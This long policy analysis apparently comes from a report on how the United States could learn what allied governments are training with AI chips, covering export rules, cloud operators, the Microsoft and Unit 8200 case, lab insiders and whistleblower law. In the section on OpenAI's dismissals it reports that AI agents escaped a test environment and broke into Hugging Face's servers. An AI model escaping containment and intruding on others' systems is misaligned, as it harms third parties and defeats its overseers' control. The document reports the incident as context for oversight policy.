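One of the two main parts of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centers anywhere in the world, including allied countries. A supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS decides these applications case by case. Computing power for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is exempt.

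The threshold is 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

About 200 GB300s, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, would be enough to reach the threshold. Tom's Hardware wrote in March 2026 that several American companies were already running clusters on the scale of 200,000 GB300s. A cluster that size has a TPP of about 12 billion, a thousand times the threshold.

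The control applies well below the frontier. At half their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster that small is hard to find by satellite, so BIS relies on suppliers and data centers, which must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how BIS tried to anticipate evasion. An operator must add up the computing power of data centers it has linked to work as a single system, so it cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them. The control also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving such customers on a significant scale have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license, or they could lose access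 to future shipments. A customer could presumably still rent a little less than the limit from each of several unconnected companies, which would not necessarily know about each other.

The other part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be sources of diversion. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to these countries, whoever the data center's customers are. Being a US ally did not exempt a country. Thailand has been a treaty ally since 1954, and Brazil belongs to the Rio Treaty, the defense pact between the United States and much of Latin America. Singapore is a close security partner without a defense treaty.

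Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt from this part, as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, and Washington still receives regular information about the chips. The exemption gives the five countries a reason to accept American operators if they want computing power quickly.

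BIS also warned governments that if they allowed evasion, it would consider import restrictions, further license requirements, a lower status for their country in the American export control system, and bans on the companies and people involved. These penalties give Washington leverage over a partner that neglects enforcement. But BIS only has to consider them, so an administration that needs the partner's help with something else can leave them unused, much as Reagan avoided cutting off aid to Pakistan.

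The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its special classification for model weights. The Commerce Department can still restrict allies' access to the most powerful American models, as it did in the summer of 2026, but it no longer has the Diffusion Rule's general system for controlling weights. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. American law therefore still covers a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Japan, even though the buyer usually does not need a license.

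### What Washington would learn about an ally's own work

Suppose a Japanese company wants to buy 150,000 H100s to train a frontier model in Japan for the Japanese government. It has no Chinese owners and will not rent the chips to anyone else. The table applies each set of conditions to this case.

| Conditions | What the company would need to do | What Washington would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Sign a one-time certification about other users and resale | That the company owned a very large cluster |
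| March 2026 draft, withdrawn | Obtain a license and assurances from Tokyo, and possibly receive American officials | Who owned the chips and where they were, plus whatever the visitors noticed |
| November 2026 rule, in force | Satisfy the seller that it will not provide significant computing power to Chinese companies | Nothing automatically, although the seller would have records of the sale |

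Washington would now learn more from a similar order by a Malaysian company, because the seller would have to apply for a license. The current system thus provides the least information about some of the countries that could most easily build an advanced AI program. This makes sense if the danger is that chips will reach China, but less so if the danger is what a close and capable ally might build for itself, as it was with South Korea in 1975.

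This difference is easy to miss because IAEA safeguards and American chip controls both use the word "diversion." Under IAEA safeguards, a government diverts nuclear material if it moves the material from peaceful use into a weapon, even if nothing leaves the country. Under American chip controls, diversion means that a forbidden customer gets the chips or the use of them. An ally that keeps every chip in its declared data center and secretly trains a dangerous model there has diverted nothing in the American sense. This comparison is an inference, but it follows directly from what each set of rules counts as a violation.

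The controls could still help reveal an allied program by accident. An American company sells most of the chips, and export law requires it to keep records that BIS can inspect. If an ally claimed to have no large AI project, an order for 150,000 chips would be hard to explain. American officials first inferred South Korea's weapons program in a similar way, from attempts to buy equipment abroad. But a sales record would not show what the chips were for, and many innocent cloud companies place large orders.

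Because BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, it could in principle also require a license for very large chip sales to every ally, on the condition that the buyer declare its biggest training runs. A veto over training on American-supplied chips would be a much larger demand than the veto over reprocessing that Washington claimed in South Korea, because reprocessing was one specialized step toward a bomb, while training is the ordinary purpose of the chips. No source examined for the three rules proposes such a veto.

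Such a condition would face practical difficulties. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubt that the State and Commerce Departments have enough staff to negotiate with dozens of governments and decide thousands of applications. They also warn that close allies could retaliate. Japan and the Netherlands make equipment that chip factories need, and the United States wants their help in keeping it from China. If they withdrew that help in retaliation, Chinese chipmakers could catch up faster. The United States would have to weigh that risk against the value of information about its allies.

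For now, the people who run an ally's data centers are best placed to know what it is training. The November rule's monthly reports cover chips sold to American companies in five countries. An American operator can learn much more than those reports have to include.

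## US cloud companies inside allied computing

An American company that runs a data center in an allied country could act as an embedded source there. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives the best public estimate of how much foreign computing such companies run. It covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment. However, a company that runs the machines does not always know what they are used for. In the closest real case, Microsoft's headquarters had to learn from journalists what its customer, an Israeli intelligence unit, was doing.

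### Who runs the data centers

In 2024, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, and found them in 123. They searched for each country's projects with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and checked the results by hand. When Perplexity returned no clear results, they turned to Google and industry databases.

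Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power. The projects, some of them only planned, totaled $360 billion. The measure is rough because large buyers get discounts and construction costs vary by country. It also counts spending on ordinary web hosting the same as spending on AI chips.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in projects with stated AI uses |
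|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

More than half of the projects had no identified operator, so the American share of investment in the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. Richardson and colleagues think 48% may be too low, since American companies account for about 75% of the investment with a known operator. But big American cloud companies tend to announce their foreign investments, so many of the unidentified operators could be local firms.

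In countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. American operators may therefore be least useful as sources in Taiwan and South Korea, where Washington once stopped nuclear programs.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the US government could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing power. They take an estimate that 54% of it is in the United States and add the American-operated share of the rest:

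0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 54% comes from a market report on hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that companies such as Amazon and Google run, and the 48% is a share of investment that includes unbuilt projects.

The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced their five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, so the study describes the American position at the start of the AI building boom better than it describes the position in late 2026.

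American chips are more widespread than American data center operators. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs. The US government therefore probably has leverage over many allied data centers where no American company could tell it what is going on.

### What an operator can see

Operators differ widely in how much they can see of their customers' work. Equinix, one of the American operators in the study, is best known for colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building for their own servers. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). A colocation provider knows who its customers are and how much electricity they use, but it does not run their servers.

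A cloud company owns the machines it rents out, so it sees more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews with providers and their privacy policies to work out what these companies record:

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment details | Yes | Often |
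| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Activity across the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity on each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Sometimes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | Normally not | Rarely needs to |

Billing records alone put a ceiling on what a customer could have trained. Suppose the Japanese company that wanted 150,000 H100 chips rents them from an American cloud provider for 30 days (about 2.6 × 10^6 seconds) instead of buying them. At their top speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, the chips could perform at most

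150,000 × (2 × 10^15) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 8 × 10^26 operations.

The provider would know that its customer had enough computing power to train a very large model, but the bill would not show whether the customer had trained one, trained hundreds of small models, or run a chatbot for the public.

Power use and network traffic can help tell these apart. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy using the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy from routine chip readings that do not expose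 the customer's data. These results are encouraging, but a cloud company handles an enormous number of jobs, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if false alarms go to a regulator.

A customer that one provider turns away can also spread its computing over several others, or over several countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Heim and colleagues suggest recording how fast a customer is computing as well as how much computing it does in total, because a customer that trains a model in stages with different providers would still need a lot of chips at each one.

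The purpose of a model is much harder to establish. A provider can probably tell that a government ministry is training a large model, but not whether the model is for translation or cyberattacks. To find out, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data, which its systems normally prevent. Confidential computing may eventually let customers prove specific facts about their work without revealing the rest, but Heim and colleagues say it still needs development.

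An operator has one big advantage over a visiting inspector, because a company that runs servers and charges for their use would quickly notice if they did not work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers.

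Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate the method as moderately effective but call it "novel", meaning nobody yet uses it to verify compliance with export controls.

### When an operator has to tell Washington

A government can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its own companies do abroad. When Microsoft runs a data center in Germany, it is therefore subject to both German and American law. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China have both passed laws that make their companies hand over data wherever it is stored.

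The main American example is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored abroad, when they receive a valid warrant or similar order. The act serves criminal investigations, and training a powerful model in an allied country is not in itself an American crime. For intelligence work, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 so that agencies could compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress had emails and phone calls in mind, and it is unclear how much of a training run's records the provision could cover.

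Both laws are better suited to investigating a suspicion than to raising one. An agency has to ask for particular data or choose a target, so a cloud company that notices a huge, unexplained training run by an allied ministry has no duty under either law to report it.

The United States came close to creating such a duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules for the identity checks. These measures covered foreign customers in general, so the reports could have included British or Japanese developers using an American cloud. Washington would have routinely learned about some allied AI programs without needing spies or a treaty.

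President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and Shah and Feldman describe the proposed regulations as "effectively dead". The chip export rule of November 2026 requires suppliers and data centers to screen for Chinese customers, but not to report what an ally is training.

Reviving the idea would cause friction with allies. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate its claims with the countries that host the data centers, as it has done since the CLOUD Act. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring could make it harder for American companies to sell to foreign governments. If those customers switched to local providers, Washington would lose information about the projects it most wants to follow.

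Shah and Feldman write that US regulators have no jurisdiction over data centers overseas, which seems to conflict with the broad legal reach that Richardson and colleagues describe. The two claims mostly concern different things. Shah and Feldman worry that Chinese tenants might spy on American companies in the same building, and Washington has little say over which tenants a foreign landlord accepts. It has much more power over an American company that runs the servers.

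### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using. Microsoft, rather than the US government, made the decision. The case involved stored surveillance data instead of frontier AI development, but it is the closest public example of an American operator stopping a partner government from using its computers for a forbidden purpose.

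Microsoft's terms of service prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians, so it had a clear rule to enforce. A government monitoring an ally's AI program today has no such clear rule, and a cloud company would have no comparable rule against an ally's large training run unless it added one to its terms, as Heim and colleagues suggest providers could do.

The Associated Press investigated the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products in February 2025, according to The New Arab. Microsoft (2025) responded to such reports on May 15, saying that its internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The inquiry included interviews with dozens of employees and an examination of documents, Microsoft said. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry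 did on other companies' clouds.

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a very different account on August 6. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reporters spoke to 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

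Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and not at the customer's files. He thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

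Both of Microsoft's reviews relied on information the company already had. The earlier one found no violation, but the later one took less than six weeks to find enough evidence to act. Microsoft said the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations". The company could presumably have seen from its records all along that the ministry was storing a great deal of data, but the records became much more useful once someone had said what the data was. An American cloud company with an allied AI customer could be in the same position, with good records of a project's scale but no reason to question its purpose.

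### Who inside Microsoft knew

The sources say that some Microsoft employees could have guessed what data Unit 8200 was storing. Microsoft engineers, some of them veterans of the unit, worked with it every day in early 2022 to build a separate area for it within Azure, according to +972 Magazine. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The executives knew that the unit had run out of space for audio files. Microsoft denied knowing about the surveillance.

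Microsoft later doubted that its Israeli staff had told headquarters everything. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that investigators examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the Israeli military after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Some of those managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli business stepped down after an internal investigation into its work with the ministry, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), which cites the Israeli newspaper Globes.

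Any plan to use American cloud operators as embedded sources faces a serious problem, because the employees who know most about a sensitive allied project will often be citizens of the allied country and may need its security clearance to work there. They could share their government's aims or risk prosecution for telling headquarters about the project. A company can therefore work on an allied program without its American management, let alone the US government, learning much about it.

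Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, from June 2026, describes measures that partly address this problem. The company is reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries and checking national security contracts more carefully before signing them. It has also given employees a way to report suspected misuse anonymously. These measures should help an engineer who wants to raise a concern, but they will do less when the engineer approves of the project.

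Israeli and Microsoft insiders provided the decisive information, but they gave it to journalists. Israeli scientists' private remarks also revealed more than the official tours during the Dimona visits of the 1960s. Washington would have less control over sources who go to the press than it had over Chang, whose CIA case officer could ask him to photograph particular documents. It would also learn what they disclosed at the same time as everyone else, including the government it wanted to question.

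### Where the data went

Microsoft cut off the services 50 days after the investigation appeared. That was much faster than Washington's decade-long effort to convert Taiwan's reactor, but apparently too slow to stop Unit 8200 from moving its archive of calls. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up report, puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. The unit seems to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

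*Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the cutoff did not damage operations. The officials had a reason to play down the loss, but their claim is plausible because they had seven weeks' warning and a customer can copy stored files to any provider with enough space.

An AI developer could save a finished model even more easily, since the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up about two terabytes, a tiny fraction of the reported archive. Continuing an interrupted training run would be harder because the developer would need to find thousands of suitable chips at short notice. Shah and Feldman report that data center vacancies have been near zero for three years. A surprise cutoff should therefore do more harm to a model still in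 training than the cutoff of Unit 8200 did to its archive.

The Decoder, again citing Globes, reports that by May 2026 the Israeli military's technology units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, which are also American companies. Microsoft could withdraw only its own services, whereas the US government could in principle make a rule for all three companies. Microsoft's public statements do not mention any request from Washington to stop the surveillance, so the case provides no evidence that the government would have wanted such a rule.

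Israel considered the risk of foreign interference well before 2025. According to +972 Magazine, its Justice Ministry warned in a 2022 opinion that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Under a separate program, Nimbus, Amazon and Google agreed to build data centers in Israel to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Local data centers offer some protection against a Dutch court but less against the US government, because American law still applies to the companies that run them.

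Berger warns that if technology companies cut off security agencies more often, the agencies may stop relying on them, especially foreign ones. European governments have similar fears of being cut off by American suppliers. An ally with those fears could keep ordinary office work on American clouds and train its most sensitive models on its own servers. Microsoft has said it cannot see what customers do on their own servers.

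## Human sources in AI laboratories and spying on allies

If an ally trains a model on its own servers, American cloud companies have no record of the work. To learn about it, Washington would probably need a source inside the laboratory, as it had in Taiwan with Chang Hsien-yi. Large AI laboratories employ hundreds of people who might notice something wrong, and researchers who study AI treaties expect them to be an important source of information. But employees can lose their jobs for talking to outsiders, even those their company has invited in, and can go to prison for talking secretly to a foreign government.

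### What an insider could know

Baker and colleagues identify which employees would know about each kind of violation. A secret data center involves the most people: builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip and power suppliers, staff in finance, procurement and law, and the researchers who use it. If a laboratory instead lies about its work at a site inspectors already know about, the people who could reveal the lie are mainly the researchers on the project and the officials who ordered it.

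The same reasoning can be applied to four jobs. Baker and colleagues do not discuss stolen models, so that column is an inference.

| Job | A large training run | Forbidden research | A stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Its purpose, data and results | The idea and its purpose, if she is on the project | A capable model that nobody on her team trained |
| Cluster engineer | How many chips run, for how long and for which team | Little, because small experiments look like ordinary work | A large unexplained file transfer, or a model with no record of training |
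| Finance officer | Chip purchases, rentals and power bills | A new unit and its salaries, but not its subject | Training costs that look too low |
| Supplier's technician | The number and type of chips and how they are connected | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

A technician or finance officer could reveal that a program exists but could rarely explain its purpose. A researcher could explain it, though perhaps only for her own project if the laboratory keeps its teams apart. Chang was so useful because, as a deputy director, he understood the technical work and also heard what officials wanted from it. The equivalent source in an AI program would be a research manager who deals with the ministry paying for the model.

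It also matters how many people are in on the secret. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (leaving out Microsoft's staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is then

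1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is about 94% for 287 people but only 18% for 20.

A government would choose employees who share its aims, and colleagues influence one another, so real employees do not decide independently whether to inform. About 14 South Korean scientists took part in the laser enrichment experiments, and no informant is known to have reported the work.

Even if AI systems take over most of the engineering, Baker and colleagues think some people could remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centers. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train these systems to refuse and report forbidden work. A government could have that training removed, but the person who removed it could tell others.

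### Ways into an allied laboratory

Some access comes with consent, through corporate ownership. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory is still based in London. American executives can therefore read the records of one of the most capable AI laboratories in any allied country, set its priorities and move its staff. The public does not know how much of this knowledge, if any, reaches the US government beyond what the law requires. Owning DeepMind also gives Google no information about other companies, such as Mistral in France, or about a project inside the British defense ministry.

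Government institutes that test AI models are another open channel. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, agreed in April 2024 to work together, and later that year jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A wider network, formed in November 2024, included Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and the European Union. But the institutes mostly test models that developers choose to show them, often just before release, and a government would not submit a model it wanted to hide. Officials who work together may pass on rumors about what else is going on in their countries, but this is an assumption.

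Researchers who change jobs or countries know what their former colleagues were working on. They may mention some of it at conferences or in job interviews, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. American diplomats picked up hints of Seoul's nuclear plans in similar conversations. Travel also gives intelligence services a chance to recruit people away from home. For example, the CIA first tried to meet Chang while he was training in Tennessee.

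No case of an American agent inside an allied AI laboratory appears to have become public. Intelligence agencies are probably interested in such laboratories, and other cases show that insiders can take out a great deal of information. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters, to benefit China. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging a meeting room used by executives. The allegation does not by itself implicate the Saudi government, but it helps explain why AI companies have become suspicious of their own staff.

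Secret recruitment would be especially awkward in Britain. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intercepted communications with the United States under arrangements dating from the 1940s, and by custom the five countries do not normally spy on one another. Recruiting sources in Britain would risk a partnership that already gives Washington a lot of information, and Washington could perhaps learn the same thing by asking.

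### Proposals for protecting and questioning insiders

Most verification proposals try to get information from insiders with the monitored government's agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI developers regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspecting side controls. Everyone would go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. There, an employee could read her employer's declarations about her own work and say whether they were true.

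This would help with one of the main weaknesses of relying on insiders, which is that they may not realize anything is wrong. A cluster engineer who knows that 20,000 chips were busy in March can spot a problem without knowing the rules if she sees that the declaration says 5,000. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, which could not include models, data or code.

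Interviews could also draw information from people who intend to hide it, because people who have agreed to lie may contradict one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and offering asylum to whistleblowers. It estimates that whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence are feasible in less than a year. That estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report, have low confidence in most of their estimates.

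They also suggest keeping track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacturing, to check that they have not joined a secret national project. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did something similar by accident in 1942, when he noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that their work had become secret. Silence would be a weaker clue today because many researchers at AI companies already publish very little. A group of well-known specialists leaving their jobs for an unnamed employer would be stronger evidence. But tracking researchers who have done nothing wrong is intrusive, and doing it in a friendly democracy would probably require that country's help.

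In his 2026 paper on research restrictions, Scher ranks intelligence gathering just behind whistleblowers for detecting covert projects. He distinguishes watching organizations already under suspicion from searching for unknown ones. In both cases, agencies could use intercepted communications and human sources, and financial records might reveal chip rentals or hiring. He thinks a secret AI research effort would be harder to find than past weapons programs.

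Scher also wants to pay whistleblowers. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards could encourage false accusations, and propose paying only when independent evidence confirms a claim. Scher also lists polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Having employees from several divisions sign statements that their organization is following the rules would be cheaper, but he expects this to fail against a competent violator.

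The United States could offer insiders money, asylum and a secure way to make contact without asking an ally's permission. Regular private interviews, which Baker and colleagues consider important for a whistleblower program to work, would need the ally's cooperation. An ally that badly wanted American chips might accept the interviews as a condition of a large sale. None of the proposals suggests this, but it would combine leverage and insider sources more openly than the United States did in Taiwan.

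### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had revealed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate.

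OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

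Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI is said to have checked the personal phones of three people. It found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

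The public evidence does not show who is right. Someone leaking trade secrets might use disappearing messages, but so might someone with a legitimate safety concern who feared retaliation. Either way, other employees have seen that contact with outside experts can end in a phone search and dismissal. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement over safety. These contacts were with American safety researchers, and an allied laboratory is unlikely to be more forgiving of an employee who had been talking to the CIA.

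OpenAI had already fired a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in similar circumstances in 2024. The official reason was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming memo he shared with outside researchers six months earlier. According to *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, Aschenbrenner says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security.

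The Hugging Face incident also shows how long an insider's warning can stay inside a company. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the firings. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August. If their account is accurate, a government can question a company directly and still not learn what its employees know.

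### Legal protection for whistleblowers

The law may not protect an employee who reports a dangerous AI project through legal channels. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

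California has partly closed this gap. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier AI developers who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has not broken any other law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people with responsibility inside the company, but not to outside research groups. There is still no equivalent federal law. Proposals are before Congress, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

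The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 to violations of the act, a protection that took effect in August 2026. Employers may not retaliate, and if they punish someone who has made a report, they must prove they had another reason. Developers must also notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, a kind of rule that is missing between Washington and its allies. An employee who knows of an undeclared model therefore has a specific violation to report.

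However, the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive does not override rules on classified information. A secret government project, which would probably worry Washington most, could therefore fall outside both. Protected reports also go to national authorities or EU bodies, so Washington would find out only if the recipients shared what they learned or the story reached the press.

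People who go directly to a foreign government can face long prison sentences. Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to pass trade secrets to a foreign power without authorization, with a maximum sentence of 14 years and no general exception for friendly countries. An engineer in London who secretly told the CIA about her laboratory's work could be prosecuted even if she acted out of concern for public safety.

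### Crypto AG

An intelligence service can also put a source inside a friendly government by secretly owning one of its suppliers. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The company sold machines with weakened encryption to many of its government customers, so that American and West German codebreakers could read messages those governments believed were secret.

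An internal CIA history called the Crypto AG operation "the intelligence coup of the century". The company sold machines to more than 120 countries over the years, and in the 1980s roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the US National Security Agency (NSA) decoded came from them. The United States could follow Egypt's communications during the Camp David peace talks of 1978 and pass Argentine military messages to Britain during the Falklands War. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so many of the governments affected were neutral or friendly, including NATO members Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. The West Germans were taken aback by how readily the Americans spied on allies.

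Only a few people at the company knew who owned it, and some of its engineers nearly spoiled the operation. In 1977 Crypto AG fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after he had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines and the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the CIA's role.

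Bühler's arrest led to press reports that the machines were rigged, and the BND, worried about exposure, sold its share to the CIA in 1993. The CIA kept its ownership until 2018. The full story came out only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF published details from the CIA history.

Allied governments reacted mildly. Most of the spying was decades old by then, and several European intelligence services had also exploited the weak machines. Switzerland suffered more because its neutrality had helped to sell the machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993. The government also suspended export licenses for a company that had bought part of the business, and the company then laid off most of its staff.

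The modern equivalent would be a chip or cloud service that secretly sent information about its users to Washington. The United States has more to lose from this now than it had in 1970. Crypto AG was one small Swiss firm, while American leverage over allied AI programs depends on governments continuing to buy from Nvidia, Microsoft and a few other companies. Even suspicion can be damaging, as Nvidia found in 2025 when Chinese regulators summoned it over alleged backdoors in its chips, which the company denied. If an ally discovered a real backdoor, it would have a strong reason to buy elsewhere, and Washington would lose both the information and the leverage.

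### The 2013 disclosures

The damage from spying on allies came much faster in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large number of secret documents. In October of that year, the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the United States had apparently been monitoring Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. She called President Obama to complain and said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable. The Guardian then published a 2006 NSA memo on 200 phone numbers that an American official had handed over, including those of 35 world leaders. According to the memo, the numbers had produced "little reportable intelligence".

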